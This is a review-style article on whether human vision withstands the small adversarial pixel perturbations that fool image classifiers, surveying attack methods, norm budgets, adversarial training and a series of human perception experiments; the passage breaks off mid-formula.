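# Is human vision robust to the small image perturbations that fool classifiers?

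## What small-norm perturbations are and why human vision is offered as proof

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a label, such as "school bus" or "panda". Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on many labelled pictures. Many of them do well on ordinary photographs, but an attacker can still fool one by changing the pixels very slightly, often so slightly that a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference. A change computed to make a classifier give a wrong label, or a label the attacker chose, is called an adversarial perturbation.

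Researchers have tried for more than a decade to build classifiers that withstand such changes, with partial success. They disagree about whether full success is possible, and human vision is often cited as evidence that it is. People still see a panda after the perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image. The argument is that human vision is already an accurate and robust object recogniser, so engineers could in principle build another.

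### The first observations

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues brought the effect in deep networks to wide notice in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a network labelled correctly, picked a wrong label, and searched by computer for the smallest change that would make the network give that label. The search succeeded for every image they tried. They got AlexNet, a network for ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), to label a varied set of pictures "ostrich" after changes that are hard to see even next to the original.

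Random changes do far less harm than computed ones. Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to pictures of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still got about half of them right. Computed changes less than a tenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. The computed changes also partly carried over to other networks, including some trained on entirely different examples.

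Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny perturbations can fool classifiers because images contain so many values. Suppose a classifier computes a score by multiplying each of n pixel values by a weight and adding up the results. An attacker moves every value by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. All these changes push the score in the same direction, so the total shift is ε times the average size of a weight times n. The shift therefore grows with n, even though each value still changes by only ε. Random noise has effects on the score that mostly cancel, because its changes aren't matched to the signs of the weights.

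Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks, though not simple sums, behave enough like them for the same approach to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes whether raising or lowering each pixel value would increase the network's error, then moves every value by ε in that direction in a single step. With an ε of 0.007, it made the network GoogLeNet classify a panda as a gibbon.

### Norms and budgets

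A computer represents a colour picture as a list of numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528. Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers tend to divide by 255 so that the scale runs from 0 to 1, and a change of 8/255 on that scale is a change of 8 on the original one.

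A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any pixel value. The L2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, which is the straight-line distance between the original and altered images in a space with one dimension per pixel value. The attacker may change an image in any way that keeps the chosen norm of the perturbation within a budget, usually written ε.

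The two norms give very different numbers for the same perturbation. If an attacker changes every one of the n values by the full L-infinity budget, the squared changes add up to n times ε squared, so that

L2 norm = ε × √n.

That is also the largest L2 norm that an L-infinity budget allows. Dividing an L2 norm by √n gives the typical (root-mean-square) change per value. Szegedy and colleagues used this measure, and their average of 0.0065 for AlexNet is about 1.7/255 per value.

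| Image size | Pixel values (n) | √n | Perturbation | Largest L2 norm | Typical change per value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 × 3 | 3,072 | 55.4 | L-infinity of 8/255 | 1.74 | 8/255 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 388 | L-infinity of 4/255 | 6.1 | 4/255 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 388 | L-infinity of 32/255 | 48.7 | 32/255 |
| 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 | 388 | L2 of 30 | 30 | about 20/255 |

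*All figures are on a 0 to 1 pixel scale. In the L-infinity rows every value moves by the full budget.*

An L2 norm therefore means little without the size of the image. A norm of 1.74, spread evenly, changes each value by 8/255 in a 32 × 32 image but by only about 1.1/255 in a 224 × 224 one. An L2 budget also lets an attacker concentrate the change. With a norm of 30, an attacker could turn about 300 pixels from black to white, enough to fill a 17 × 17 square, and leave the rest of the image unchanged. An L-infinity budget of 32/255 rules this out because no value may change by more than about an eighth of the scale, although it allows a larger total change.

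Neither norm measures how different two images look to people. In *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, Zhao (2026) describes the region around an image as a threat model, which specifies what an attacker can do, and warns that it does not fully capture perceptual similarity. A faint brightening of the whole picture and a fine checkerboard can have the same norm but look nothing alike. The same change can also be more visible in a dark part of a picture than in a bright one.

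Screen size and viewing distance also complicate the comparison, because a network receives the stored numbers and a person receives light from a display. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) sat participants 61 cm from a screen and showed each image 15.24 cm wide, so that it filled 14.2 degrees of the visual field. The eye resolves fine detail only in about the central 5 degrees, and resolution falls steadily outside them. An image 224 pixels wide that filled the same 14.2 degrees would have about 16 pixels per degree. From twice as far away it would have about 31, and a pattern that alternates from pixel to pixel would be twice as fine on the retina, though its norm would be the same.

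*Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2018) points out that the change in the panda picture is often too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. People may therefore miss some perturbations because of the limits of their eyes or their screens, in which case their immunity would reveal little about how the brain tells a panda from a gibbon. Experiments on people need to report the viewing conditions along with the perturbation budget.

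### Attacks and adversarial training

In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the perturbation with full knowledge of the target system. For a neural network, this means knowing every weight, so the attacker can compute exactly how the network's error responds to each pixel value. The common method, projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign step many times with a smaller step size. It starts from a random point within the budget, moves every pixel value slightly in the direction that increases the error, brings any value that exceeds the budget back within it, and recomputes the directions for the new image.

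Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly after an attack that stays within a stated limit on perturbation size. A weak attack can miss harmful perturbations, so a classifier's measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst perturbations. Zhao therefore holds that a single failed attack is no evidence of robustness, unlike a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no perturbation within the limit changes the classifier's answer. To make results comparable, researchers now often use AutoAttack, a standard set of four automated attacks.

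An ordinary classifier is a network that has learned from unaltered images and has no defence against perturbations. Adversarial training, the best-known defence, puts the attack inside the learning process. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues cut a digit classifier's error on fast-gradient images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its usual form as a problem with two nested parts:

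$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\ x+\delta,\ y)\Big]$$

Here x is a training image, y its correct label, δ the perturbation, θ the network's adjustable weights, and L the loss, a number that grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner maximum represents an attacker who finds, for each image, the perturbation within the budget that makes the loss largest. The outer minimum represents a trainer who chooses the weights that make the average of those worst losses as small as possible. In practice, for each batch of images, the computer attacks the current network and then adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images. A network trained this way is called an adversarially trained classifier.

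Mądry and colleagues applied the method to CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes, limiting perturbations to an L-infinity norm of 8/255. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design with ordinary training. Under a 20-step white-box attack, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. The method made the network considerably more robust but somewhat less accurate on unaltered images. The network still misclassified more than half the attacked images, though perturbations of this size seldom trouble a human viewer.

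In a transfer attack, an attacker computes a perturbation on one system and tries it on another. This works between networks because separately trained networks share some weaknesses, and an attacker can make the attack stronger by computing one perturbation that fools several networks at once. When researchers show perturbed images to people or animals, the network they used to compute the perturbation is called the guide model.

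### The argument from human vision

Stated in full, the existence-proof argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People give photographs the right label, and they keep giving the right label under every perturbation within a small budget.
2. The human visual system is a physical system that takes in an image and returns a label, so it is a classifier.
3. Therefore a classifier that is both accurate and robust to small perturbations is possible.

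Theorists have cited human vision as evidence that robust classifiers exist. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) listed four mutually exclusive reasons why every known classifier might be vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much training data, finding one takes an impractical amount of computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. They argued against the first by noting that "humans seem to be robust classifiers" with a low error rate. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) made the same argument in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, and added that people seem to be efficient robust classifiers. If so, human vision is also evidence against the possibility that robust classifiers exist but run too slowly to be useful.

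This conclusion rules out only one of Bubeck and colleagues' four explanations, since the existence of a robust classifier does not show that anyone can train one with the available data and computers. It also does not imply that a robust machine would see as people do. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik and Sipper (2026) collected judgements from 60 people on 1,008 images generated to make robust classifiers disagree with one another. The four adversarially trained classifiers predicted people's answers better than chance, but clearly less well than the majority answer of other people did.

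Elsayed and colleagues write that if researchers knew for certain that the brain resists some class of adversarial perturbations, that would be "an existence proof for a similar mechanism in machine learning security". If researchers instead knew for certain that perturbations can fool the brain, they suggest, the field should perhaps stop trying to make individual models robust and build systems that are "secure despite including non-robust machine learning components". The second possibility matters as much for policy as the first, because a goal that no known system meets, including human vision, is a weaker guide for directing research effort.

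Few people would dispute the second premise, although a person sees the picture through an eye and can look at it more than once. The argument depends mainly on the first premise, which has weaker and stronger versions. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) defends a weak version, that human vision fails under extreme rotation, scaling or blur but is still much more robust than current systems. This supports the claim that machines can become more robust than they are now, but not that they can reach near-perfect robust accuracy at a given perturbation budget. By contrast, *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations* (2021) treats a person in front of a monitor as another image classifier, subject to the mathematical limits on all classifiers, and concludes that human vision is not robust either.

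The premise that human vision is robust can also become true by definition. If the right label for an altered image is whatever people call it, no perturbation can fool them. The same happens if "adversarial" means "imperceptible", because a change that alters what a person sees is then no longer adversarial. Many applications add this requirement, according to *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026). Elsayed and colleagues avoid both problems by counting an answer as a mistake when it differs from the label that people gave the original image. They assume, as Szegedy and colleagues did in 2013, that a small perturbation doesn't change the true class. That assumption is open to doubt at larger perturbation budgets, where some attacked images no longer show their original class.

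### Why evidence from people is lopsided

The first premise is about every permitted image, and no experiment can show a person more than a tiny fraction of them. In a 32 × 32 colour image with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 stored values can stay the same or move up to eight steps in either direction. That gives 17 options per value and roughly 10 to the power of 3,780 permitted images. The number matters less for a network, because a white-box attack uses the network's weights to search for the most damaging image in the set.

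Nobody can steer a person's responses this way, because it requires the weights or something equivalent, which nobody can read out of a living brain. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) accordingly calls the human classification function "inaccessible" and "implicit". An attacker who lacks a machine's weights can sometimes query it instead, submitting many slightly different images and watching how the answers change. With a person this soon becomes impractical. A naive version needs at least one query per pixel value, or 150,528 for a single 224 × 224 image, while Elsayed and colleagues' participants completed between 140 and 950 trials each. Transfer attacks are therefore the only kind so far possible against people.

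Most of what people believe about human robustness also comes from transfer attacks, though informal ones. A reader who looks at the panda and still sees a panda is looking at an image made to fool GoogLeNet. It was the worst image the attacker could find for that network, and there was no reason to expect it to be the worst for a human.

Researchers have run both kinds of attack on the same network, and the results show how misleading such a test can be. Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with seven-step perturbations, all within 8/255. Perturbations computed on an ordinary classifier of the same design left it with 86.0% accuracy, barely below its 87.3% on unaltered images, so this test alone would have made the network look almost immune. Accuracy fell to 64.2% when the perturbations were computed on a second, independently trained copy of the robust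 network, and to 50.0% when they were computed on the network itself. Using 20 steps instead of seven in that last attack reduced accuracy to 45.8%.

The choice of guide model matters because a poor one makes the target look more robust than it is. Szegedy and colleagues also found that images that always fooled one of their digit classifiers fooled the others at rates from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. The human brain differs from any network far more than those classifiers differed from one another, so we have little reason to be confident that a given guide model is a good one for people.

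An experiment on people can thus give a lower bound on their sensitivity at a given perturbation budget, but not an upper bound. If a perturbation made with a guide model affects people, the worst perturbation within the same budget must affect them at least as much. If it has no effect, the result rules out only that perturbation under those viewing conditions, and a better guide model might find one that works.

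The lower bound holds only for the budget tested and larger ones, so an effect at 32/255 does not show that there is one at 4/255. It is also limited to the viewing time and task in the experiment, since a person who sees a picture for a fraction of a second may make a mistake that the same person would avoid with more time. To show that people and networks respond to the same features, an experimenter must also show that the perturbation did more than degrade the picture. That requirement is irrelevant to the first premise of the existence-proof argument, because a mistake within the budget counts against the premise whatever its cause.

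Elsayed and colleagues found that perturbations affected people who saw the images briefly but had little effect on people without a time limit. They offered two explanations. Unhurried viewers may be more robust, perhaps because of feedback connections in the visual cortex that the guide models lacked. Or they may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that can't be found using networks without such feedback. Failing to fool unhurried viewers fits both explanations equally well, but fooling them with a small perturbation would count against the first.

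## People shown perturbations made with ordinary classifiers

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues fooled neural networks with nearly invisible changes to images. Elsayed and colleagues were the first to test thoroughly whether such changes affect people, in 2018. They wanted to know whether any effect existed, so they designed the experiment to make one more likely. They computed each perturbation on ten networks at once, allowed it to be large, adjusted the networks to account for the limits of the eye, and showed participants each picture only briefly.

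### Perturbed photographs seen for 63 milliseconds

The photographs came from ImageNet. Many of its 1,000 classes, such as "Chesapeake Bay retriever", mean little to ordinary viewers, so the researchers merged some of them into six familiar classes and grouped these as pets (cat and dog), hazard (spider and snake) and vegetables (broccoli and cabbage). Each session used one group. The researchers also removed photographs that people could sort by colour or brightness alone. A picture with a large green lawn, for instance, was nearly always of a dog.

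The ten guide models were convolutional networks, which analyse a picture by applying small filters across it, layer after layer. The researchers placed a retinal layer in front of each network to blur the picture more strongly farther from the centre. They set the amount of blur from measurements of the macaque visual system and from the participant's distance to the screen. Without this layer, an attack might put much of its allowed change into fine detail near the edge of the picture, which a network can detect but a person looking at the centre can't.

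To make the networks mistake a cat for a dog, the researchers repeated the fast gradient sign step to raise the networks' combined probability for "dog". The step size was 2, and no pixel value could change by more than 32 in total, on a scale from 0 to 255. They kept only the pictures that fooled all ten networks. They also tested the attack on two other networks, one of them adversarially trained, and it succeeded 57% to 89% of the time, depending on the network and the kind of picture.

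A perturbation limit of 32/255 is large by the standards of research on classifiers. The researchers also compressed each photograph's pixel values into the range from 40 to 215, so that the perturbation could not push any value outside the 0–255 scale. A change of 32 is about 18% of that compressed range. Participants could see the perturbation, but the researchers judged it too weak to change what a picture showed to someone with time to look.

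Thirty-eight people took part. Each trial began with a cross in the middle of the screen to show them where to look. The photograph then appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by ten random high-contrast patterns for 20 milliseconds each. Participants had a little over two seconds to press one of two buttons to say, for example, whether they had seen a cat or a dog.

Psychologists call such patterns masks. The brain can keep processing a picture after it disappears from the screen, and a mask interrupts this by giving it something else to process. The short exposure caused people to make mistakes even on clean photographs, so a weak perturbation could show up as a few extra mistakes. It also left little time for feedback, the signals that later visual areas send back to earlier ones. The guide models had no feedback, so people should resemble them more closely when hurried.

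Each picture appeared in one of four conditions:

| Condition | What participants saw | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| image | A clean photograph, such as a cat | How often people make mistakes without any perturbation |
| adv | The photograph with a perturbation towards the other class in the pair, at 32/255 | Whether the perturbation adds mistakes |
| flip | The photograph with the same perturbation turned upside down | Whether any perturbation of that strength and texture adds as many mistakes |
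| false | A photograph of something else, such as an aeroplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two classes, at 40/255 | Whether the perturbation steers people's choice when both answers are wrong |

People could make more mistakes on adv pictures than on clean ones just because the perturbation makes the pictures noisier. The flip condition tests this by turning the perturbation upside down, which keeps its strength and kinds of pattern but stops it lining up with the photograph. The two further networks chose the targeted class for at most 1.5% of flip pictures, so flipping the perturbation removes nearly all of its effect on a network.

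People might do worse on adv than on flip only because the adv perturbation covers important parts of the photograph. For example, it could obscure a cat's ears, while the upside-down perturbation in flip would miss them. The false condition rules out this explanation because its photograph shows neither a cat nor a dog, so obscuring parts of it gives no reason to press one button rather than the other. If participants still favour the class that the attacker aimed for, the perturbation probably contains something that resembles that class to them.

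The researchers counted how many participants were less accurate on adv pictures than on the pictures in the two comparison conditions:

| Group | Participants | Less accurate on adv than on clean pictures | Less accurate on adv than on flip pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 35 | 29 (83%) | 22 (63%) |
| Hazard | 24 | 19 (79%) | 16 (67%) |
| Vegetables | 32 | 21 (66%) | 23 (72%) |

If the perturbation had had no effect, about half of the participants would have done worse on adv pictures. Averaged over all trials, the difference between adv and flip was statistically clear for pets and vegetables and borderline for hazard (spiders and snakes). In the false condition, participants in all three groups chose the targeted class more than half the time. This preference was strongest in the hazard group and weakest in the vegetables group. It was reliable among quicker answers but not among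 slower ones.

The effect on people was small. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) republished the data in more detail and estimated that people's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher on adv pictures than on flip pictures (95% confidence interval). This interval may be somewhat too narrow, because the 91 error rates behind it come from only 38 people, many of whom worked on two or three groups. The two networks not used to compute the perturbations were affected far more, with accuracy 72 to 89 points lower on adv pictures than on flip pictures.

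Elsayed and colleagues noticed that the perturbations tended to break up the edges of objects, create new edges by raising contrast, alter texture, and make use of dark regions, where a change of a given size is easier to see. They ran no controlled test of any of these patterns, so this account of how the perturbations changed the pictures is less certain.

### The same perturbations without a time limit

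The 2018 paper contains little evidence about what people see when they have time to look. The researchers compared accuracy after brief and long looks for only one photograph, a spider that hurried participants often took for a snake, and the long-look figure came from an email survey of 13 people. For the other photographs, they invited readers to look at the printed pictures and confirm that the original object is still there.

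They also found an exception, a cat photograph that already looked somewhat like a dog and looked more like one after perturbation, even on long inspection. They saw a hint of this effect at a perturbation budget as small as 8/255. They did not use this picture in the experiment and noted that typical pictures did not fool people who had time to look.

Their two explanations, protective feedback and weaknesses that the guide models cannot reveal, apply only if hurried and unhurried people really differ. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested how far the effect depends on time. When 50 people did the cat-and-dog task online with no time limit, they mislabelled 13.5% of the adversarial pictures and 8.9% of the control pictures.

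That 4.6-point gap lies within the 4 to 9 points found under time pressure, so the effect did not clearly disappear without the time limit. The comparison is loose because participants under time pressure worked in a laboratory and saw all three groups, while those without a limit worked online and saw only cats and dogs. Inattentive online workers would also make some mistakes, but these should raise the error rate equally in both conditions.

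Veerabadran and colleagues concluded that some of the effect at 32/255 may come from the perturbation obscuring parts of the picture that people need to tell the two animals apart. If so, the extra mistakes are weaker evidence that people and networks share features. They are still evidence against the premise that people give the right label under every perturbation within the budget, at least for a budget as large as 32/255. The results easily support the much weaker claim that people resist these perturbations better than the networks do, since unhurried people labelled 86.5% of the adversarial pictures correctly and the two further networks labelled at most 17% correctly.

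Observers in *Benchmarking the speed–accuracy tradeoff in object recognition by humans and neural networks* were more accurate when they took longer, whether the experimenters altered the colour, blurred the picture or added noise. If people also do better on adversarial images when they have more time, the improvement therefore need not come from a defence specific to adversarial perturbations. It also would not show that feedback is responsible, although some networks with feedback or sideways connections have proved more robust than networks without them.

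In experiments reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), even people with ample time often mislabelled pictures produced by common attacks.

### Choosing between two versions of one photograph

Elsayed and colleagues needed a large perturbation budget and a very short exposure because the original object dominates what people see. With more time, people would still recognize a clear photograph of an omelette that had been perturbed to look like a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues measured weaker effects by showing people two versions of the same photograph side by side and asking a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Both versions showed the same object, so any consistent preference had to come from the perturbations.

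The pair stayed on the screen until the participant pressed a key. The researchers tested perturbation budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255, all smaller than the 2018 budget. They ran three main experiments online with just under 400 people each. Every participant completed 104 trials, eight of which had an obvious answer (an unperturbed dog next to a cat, for instance). People who failed these checks were excluded.

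The participants used their own computers, so the researchers could not fix the size of the picture or the distance to the screen. To compensate, they randomly rotated, shrank and shifted the picture at each step of calculating the attack, and searched for a perturbation that worked on average across these changes. They used six networks as guide models.

Each of the three experiments paired the versions in a different way:

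- **A cat made more or less cat-like.** One version had a perturbation that raised the networks' confidence in the true class, and the other had one that lowered it. The question is natural, but a perturbation could make a cat more cat-like merely by sharpening the picture, and less cat-like by blurring it.
- **A perturbation and its mirror image.** The photograph showed something other than the class in the question. One version had a perturbation towards that class, and the other had the same perturbation reversed from left to right. The two perturbations matched in strength, but the one that lined up with the photograph could look more distorted, and people might have chosen on that basis. A separate test found that it did look more distorted, but that distortion did not explain people's choices.
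- **Two different targets.** One version of, say, an omelette had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other a perturbation towards "truck". Participants saw such pairs under both questions, in separate blocks of trials. Someone who simply preferred the sharper or noisier version would choose it both times, so that habit could not produce the result. The drawback is that the question sounds odd, and people may interpret it differently.

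In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more often than expected by chance. Averaged over the four budgets, they did so on roughly 53% to 55% of trials in the experiment where the photograph already showed the class in the question, and on roughly 55% to 57% in each of the other two. The preference grew with the budget and was reliable at every budget, including 2/255.

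At the smallest budget, 2/255, participants in the experiment with two targets agreed with the networks on 52% of trials. The average over all four budgets was about 56%, so the three larger budgets must have averaged around 57%. A network not used to compute the perturbations, given the same kind of choice at 2/255, agreed with them on 85.3% of trials.

The 52% figure is barely above chance. If the researchers divided the 96 ordinary trials equally among the budgets, each person made 24 choices at 2/255. Guessing would match the networks on about 12 of these, and the average participant matched them on about 12.5. If a person either picks up the perturbation and chooses accordingly or misses it and guesses, people picked it up on about 4% of trials. The same calculation gives about 71% for the network. The effect is detectable only because several hundred people each made many choices.

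The shift in preference also does not mean that participants saw the omelette as a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single perturbed pictures, the participants made relatively few mistakes, even at 16/255. The comparison task therefore gives no example of a small perturbation that changes the label an unhurried person gives, and its results are consistent with the first premise.

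The results count against a common explanation of why people are immune, that the perturbations are meaningless noise to the human visual system or too faint for it to register. Perturbations of 2/255 had a measurable effect in the direction the networks predicted. Across individual pictures, people's preferences also correlated weakly (0.13 to 0.29) with those of a network outside the set of guide models.

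A weak preference could change someone's label for a picture that is already ambiguous, such as one that could be a cat or a dog. The unusual cat photograph in the 2018 paper seems to be an example. The experiments did not measure how many ordinary photographs are this ambiguous, so the results do not show how often a small perturbation would change an unhurried person's answer.

The 2018 and 2023 results are not independent. All seven people who wrote the 2018 paper also worked on the 2023 one, and the first experiment in the later paper is the 2018 experiment with fuller statistics. The comparison task is new, and the participants' responses are public, so others can check the analysis. But only a new experiment by another group would show whether the effect at 2/255 also occurs with other photographs and guide models.

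### Guessing the label that a machine gave

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone asked whether people can work out how a machine has misread a picture. They ran eight experiments on images that other researchers had made to fool networks. They told most participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some images and asked them to pick the machine's answers from a list. In one version, they instead asked "What is this?"

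In five of the eight experiments, participants saw fooling images rather than altered photographs. Fooling images are patterns that a network confidently labels as a familiar object although they don't depict one in any ordinary sense. One looked like an orange-yellow blob, which the network AlexNet labeled a bagel. Others looked like television static.

Zhou and Firestone reported that between 81% and 98% of participants agreed with the machine at rates above chance. They concluded that human intuition is a more reliable guide to a machine's mistakes than researchers had assumed. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the same data and reached a much less impressive figure by asking how often the average participant agreed:

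| Images | Answers to choose from | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns, machine's label or a random one | 2 | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, machine's first or second choice | 2 | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns, all labels | 48 | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling patterns, "What is this?" | 48 | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
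| Patterns like television static | 8 | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | 9 | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 2 | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-rendered objects with altered surfaces | 2 | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

The two measures differ most in the experiments with 48 labels. A participant who guesses would match the machine on one image out of 48 on average. Zhou and Firestone counted participants as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on two or more images, and also counted half of those who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of people would pass this test by guessing. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments agreed with the machine on half or more of the images.

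Agreement was still well above chance, but in the 48-label experiments it came largely from a minority of images. One picture that the classifier labelled a chain-link fence did look like one, and people chose the same label. On 21 of the 48 images, agreement was at or below chance. Dujmović and colleagues suspected that on many of the others people were making educated guesses from superficial features such as colour, which rule out most of the labels but don't single out one.

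In the first of five new experiments, each with 200 participants, half of the participants saw ten of the original fooling images, each with the machine's label and three random ones. They picked the machine's label 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The other half chose between the machine's label and wrong labels selected to share some visible feature with the image. For example, one image contained a glowing orange curve, which the machine had called a volcano, and the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Agreement with the machine fell to 28.5% in this group. The network had been over 99% confident in its label with all 999 alternatives available.

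The other four experiments varied the images. When Dujmović and colleagues replaced each fooling image with another made by the same method for the same class, agreement ranged from well above chance for the most convincing images to below chance for the least convincing. Agreement was about 26% for images made to fool networks trained on ImageNet, where guessing would give 10%, but close to chance for images made to fool digit classifiers. The researchers then generated their own static-like images from random pixels and asked participants to find the one that contained, for example, a robin. People did no better than chance overall, and no single image produced reliable agreement.

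Their last experiment used 20 images that at least nine out of ten networks had put in the same class with high confidence. Two randomly chosen networks agreed on the label more than 90% of the time. When the alternatives shared features with the image, a randomly chosen person agreed with a randomly chosen network only about 10% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. People agreed with one another more than they agreed with the networks. An image that nearly all the networks put in the same class can therefore look little like that class to people.

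This result fits poorly with Zhou and Firestone's conjecture that people will tend to see a resemblance to the target class if an attack makes noise that a physical sensor can detect and its images also work on other systems and from other viewpoints. The 20 images were plainly visible and fooled nearly all the networks, but people preferred other labels when they had plausible ones to choose from. When the alternatives were random, people favoured the machine's label, so there was some resemblance, but it was not specific enough to identify the class.

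None of these experiments limited perturbations to a small norm budget such as 8/255 or 4/255. The fooling patterns and static-like images are not perturbations of a photograph and have no correct label, so choosing the "wrong" label for one is not evidence against human robustness. The digits started as ordinary pictures, but the attack altered up to 14% of their pixels, often in places that matter for reading them.

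The patches covered only about 2% of a photograph, but the changes within them could be very large. Changing 2% of the values in a 224 × 224 colour image by their full range would give an L2 norm of about 55, which is more than an L-infinity limit of 32/255 allows over the whole image. The rendered objects had visibly altered surfaces.

Zhou and Firestone acknowledged they had not tested pictures like the panda that a network labels a gibbon, and doubted that people could find the gibbon even if they had to choose between labels. They considered such pictures less relevant to comparing people with machines, because a small rotation or change of scale often makes the machine's answer correct again and because of the limits of eyes and screens.

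Dujmović and colleagues replied that the limits of human eyesight cannot be the main reason why people and networks respond differently. The same method had produced some images that people could decipher and others that they could not, and there was no reason to think that only the undecipherable ones relied on invisible detail. Other attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see.

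That dispute is about whether networks are good models of human vision. Low agreement between people and machines is evidence that they are not, but it has little bearing on whether people are robust. A person might ignore the features that today's networks use and still be vulnerable to perturbations of features that only people use. Dujmović and colleagues accepted that superficial features play some part in human recognition and considered the small effect in the 2018 experiment consistent with this.

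### How much depends on the guide model

Elsayed and colleagues suspected that the retinal blur layer and the use of many networks were both important for the effect on people. They based this on how one perturbed cat photograph looked without the blur or with fewer networks, and did not test either change on participants. Veerabadran and colleagues later tested the blur in their comparison task and did not detect that it reliably strengthened people's preferences.

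They did find a difference between convolutional networks and self-attention networks, which split a picture into patches and combine information across all of them. They trained both kinds on the same data and reached almost the same accuracy on ImageNet (86.3% and 86.6%). They then used each kind to perturb the same photograph towards the same class at 16/255, and asked people which version looked more like that class. People chose the self-attention version on roughly 60% to 63% of trials.

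One likely reason is that more of the changes made with self-attention networks fell along the edges of objects. People tended to prefer whichever version had the stronger edges in its perturbation, though this correlation was weak (0.16). The advantage of self-attention networks was clear only when people compared the two directly. When the researchers ran the two-target experiment separately for each type of network, the results were 52.5% for self-attention and 51.5% for convolutional networks, a difference too small to be reliable.

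A person's measured sensitivity can thus change with the guide model while the photographs, the budget and the task stay the same. The figure of 52% at 2/255 is a lower bound on how far some perturbation of that size could shift people's preferences in that task, and there is no reason to think six ordinary classifiers found the strongest one. The researchers also limited the attack by requiring each perturbation to survive rotation, shrinking and shifting. An attacker who knew exactly how someone would view the picture would not need that requirement.

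Ordinary convolutional networks and self-attention networks don't learn to ignore small changes that people ignore. Adversarial training makes a network more likely to ignore them, and perturbations computed on adversarially trained classifiers affect people considerably more than those computed on ordinary classifiers.

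## People shown perturbations made with adversarially trained classifiers

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, measured the size of this difference. "ANN" stands for artificial neural network. They use "robustified" to mean adversarially trained and "wormhole" to mean a small change to a picture that makes the viewer see it as belonging to a very different category. The conference version was titled *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*.

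The researchers had reason to expect that perturbations made with an adversarially trained guide model would affect people more. Such a network ignores many faint patterns, so an attacker has to change the picture in other ways, and the resulting changes often look meaningful to people. Recordings from monkeys' brains had also supported this expectation.

### Four guide models and nine kinds of animal

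The photographs came from a reduced version of ImageNet with nine animal categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. All four guide models were ResNet-50 networks, a common convolutional design. They differed only in the L2 budget of the attacks used in training, which was 0 for the ordinary classifier and 1, 3 or 10 for the adversarially trained ones. The perturbations shown to people had separate budgets, ranging from 0.1 to 50.

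The researchers perturbed each photograph in two ways. An untargeted perturbation lowered the guide model's confidence in the photograph's own category, and any other category could take its place. A targeted perturbation raised the guide model's confidence in one chosen category, with eight possible targets for each photograph. Both used projected gradient descent under an L2 budget, with 200 steps at the smallest budget and 2,000 at the largest.

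Gaziv and colleagues also tried a method with no guide model. They picked a random photograph of the target category and blended it into the original until the change reached the same perturbation budget.

They recruited 119 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In each trial, a picture about 6 degrees wide appeared for 200 milliseconds, followed by a blank grey screen for another 200. Nine category buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants had unlimited time to press one. Unlike Elsayed and colleagues, they used no mask.

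A few trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. Anyone paying attention would name these correctly, so mistakes on them revealed how often a participant answered at random. The researchers used this lapse rate, γ, to correct each participant's results. If a participant chose some category on a share p̂ of trials, the corrected share was

$$p = \frac{\hat{p} - \gamma/9}{1-\gamma}$$

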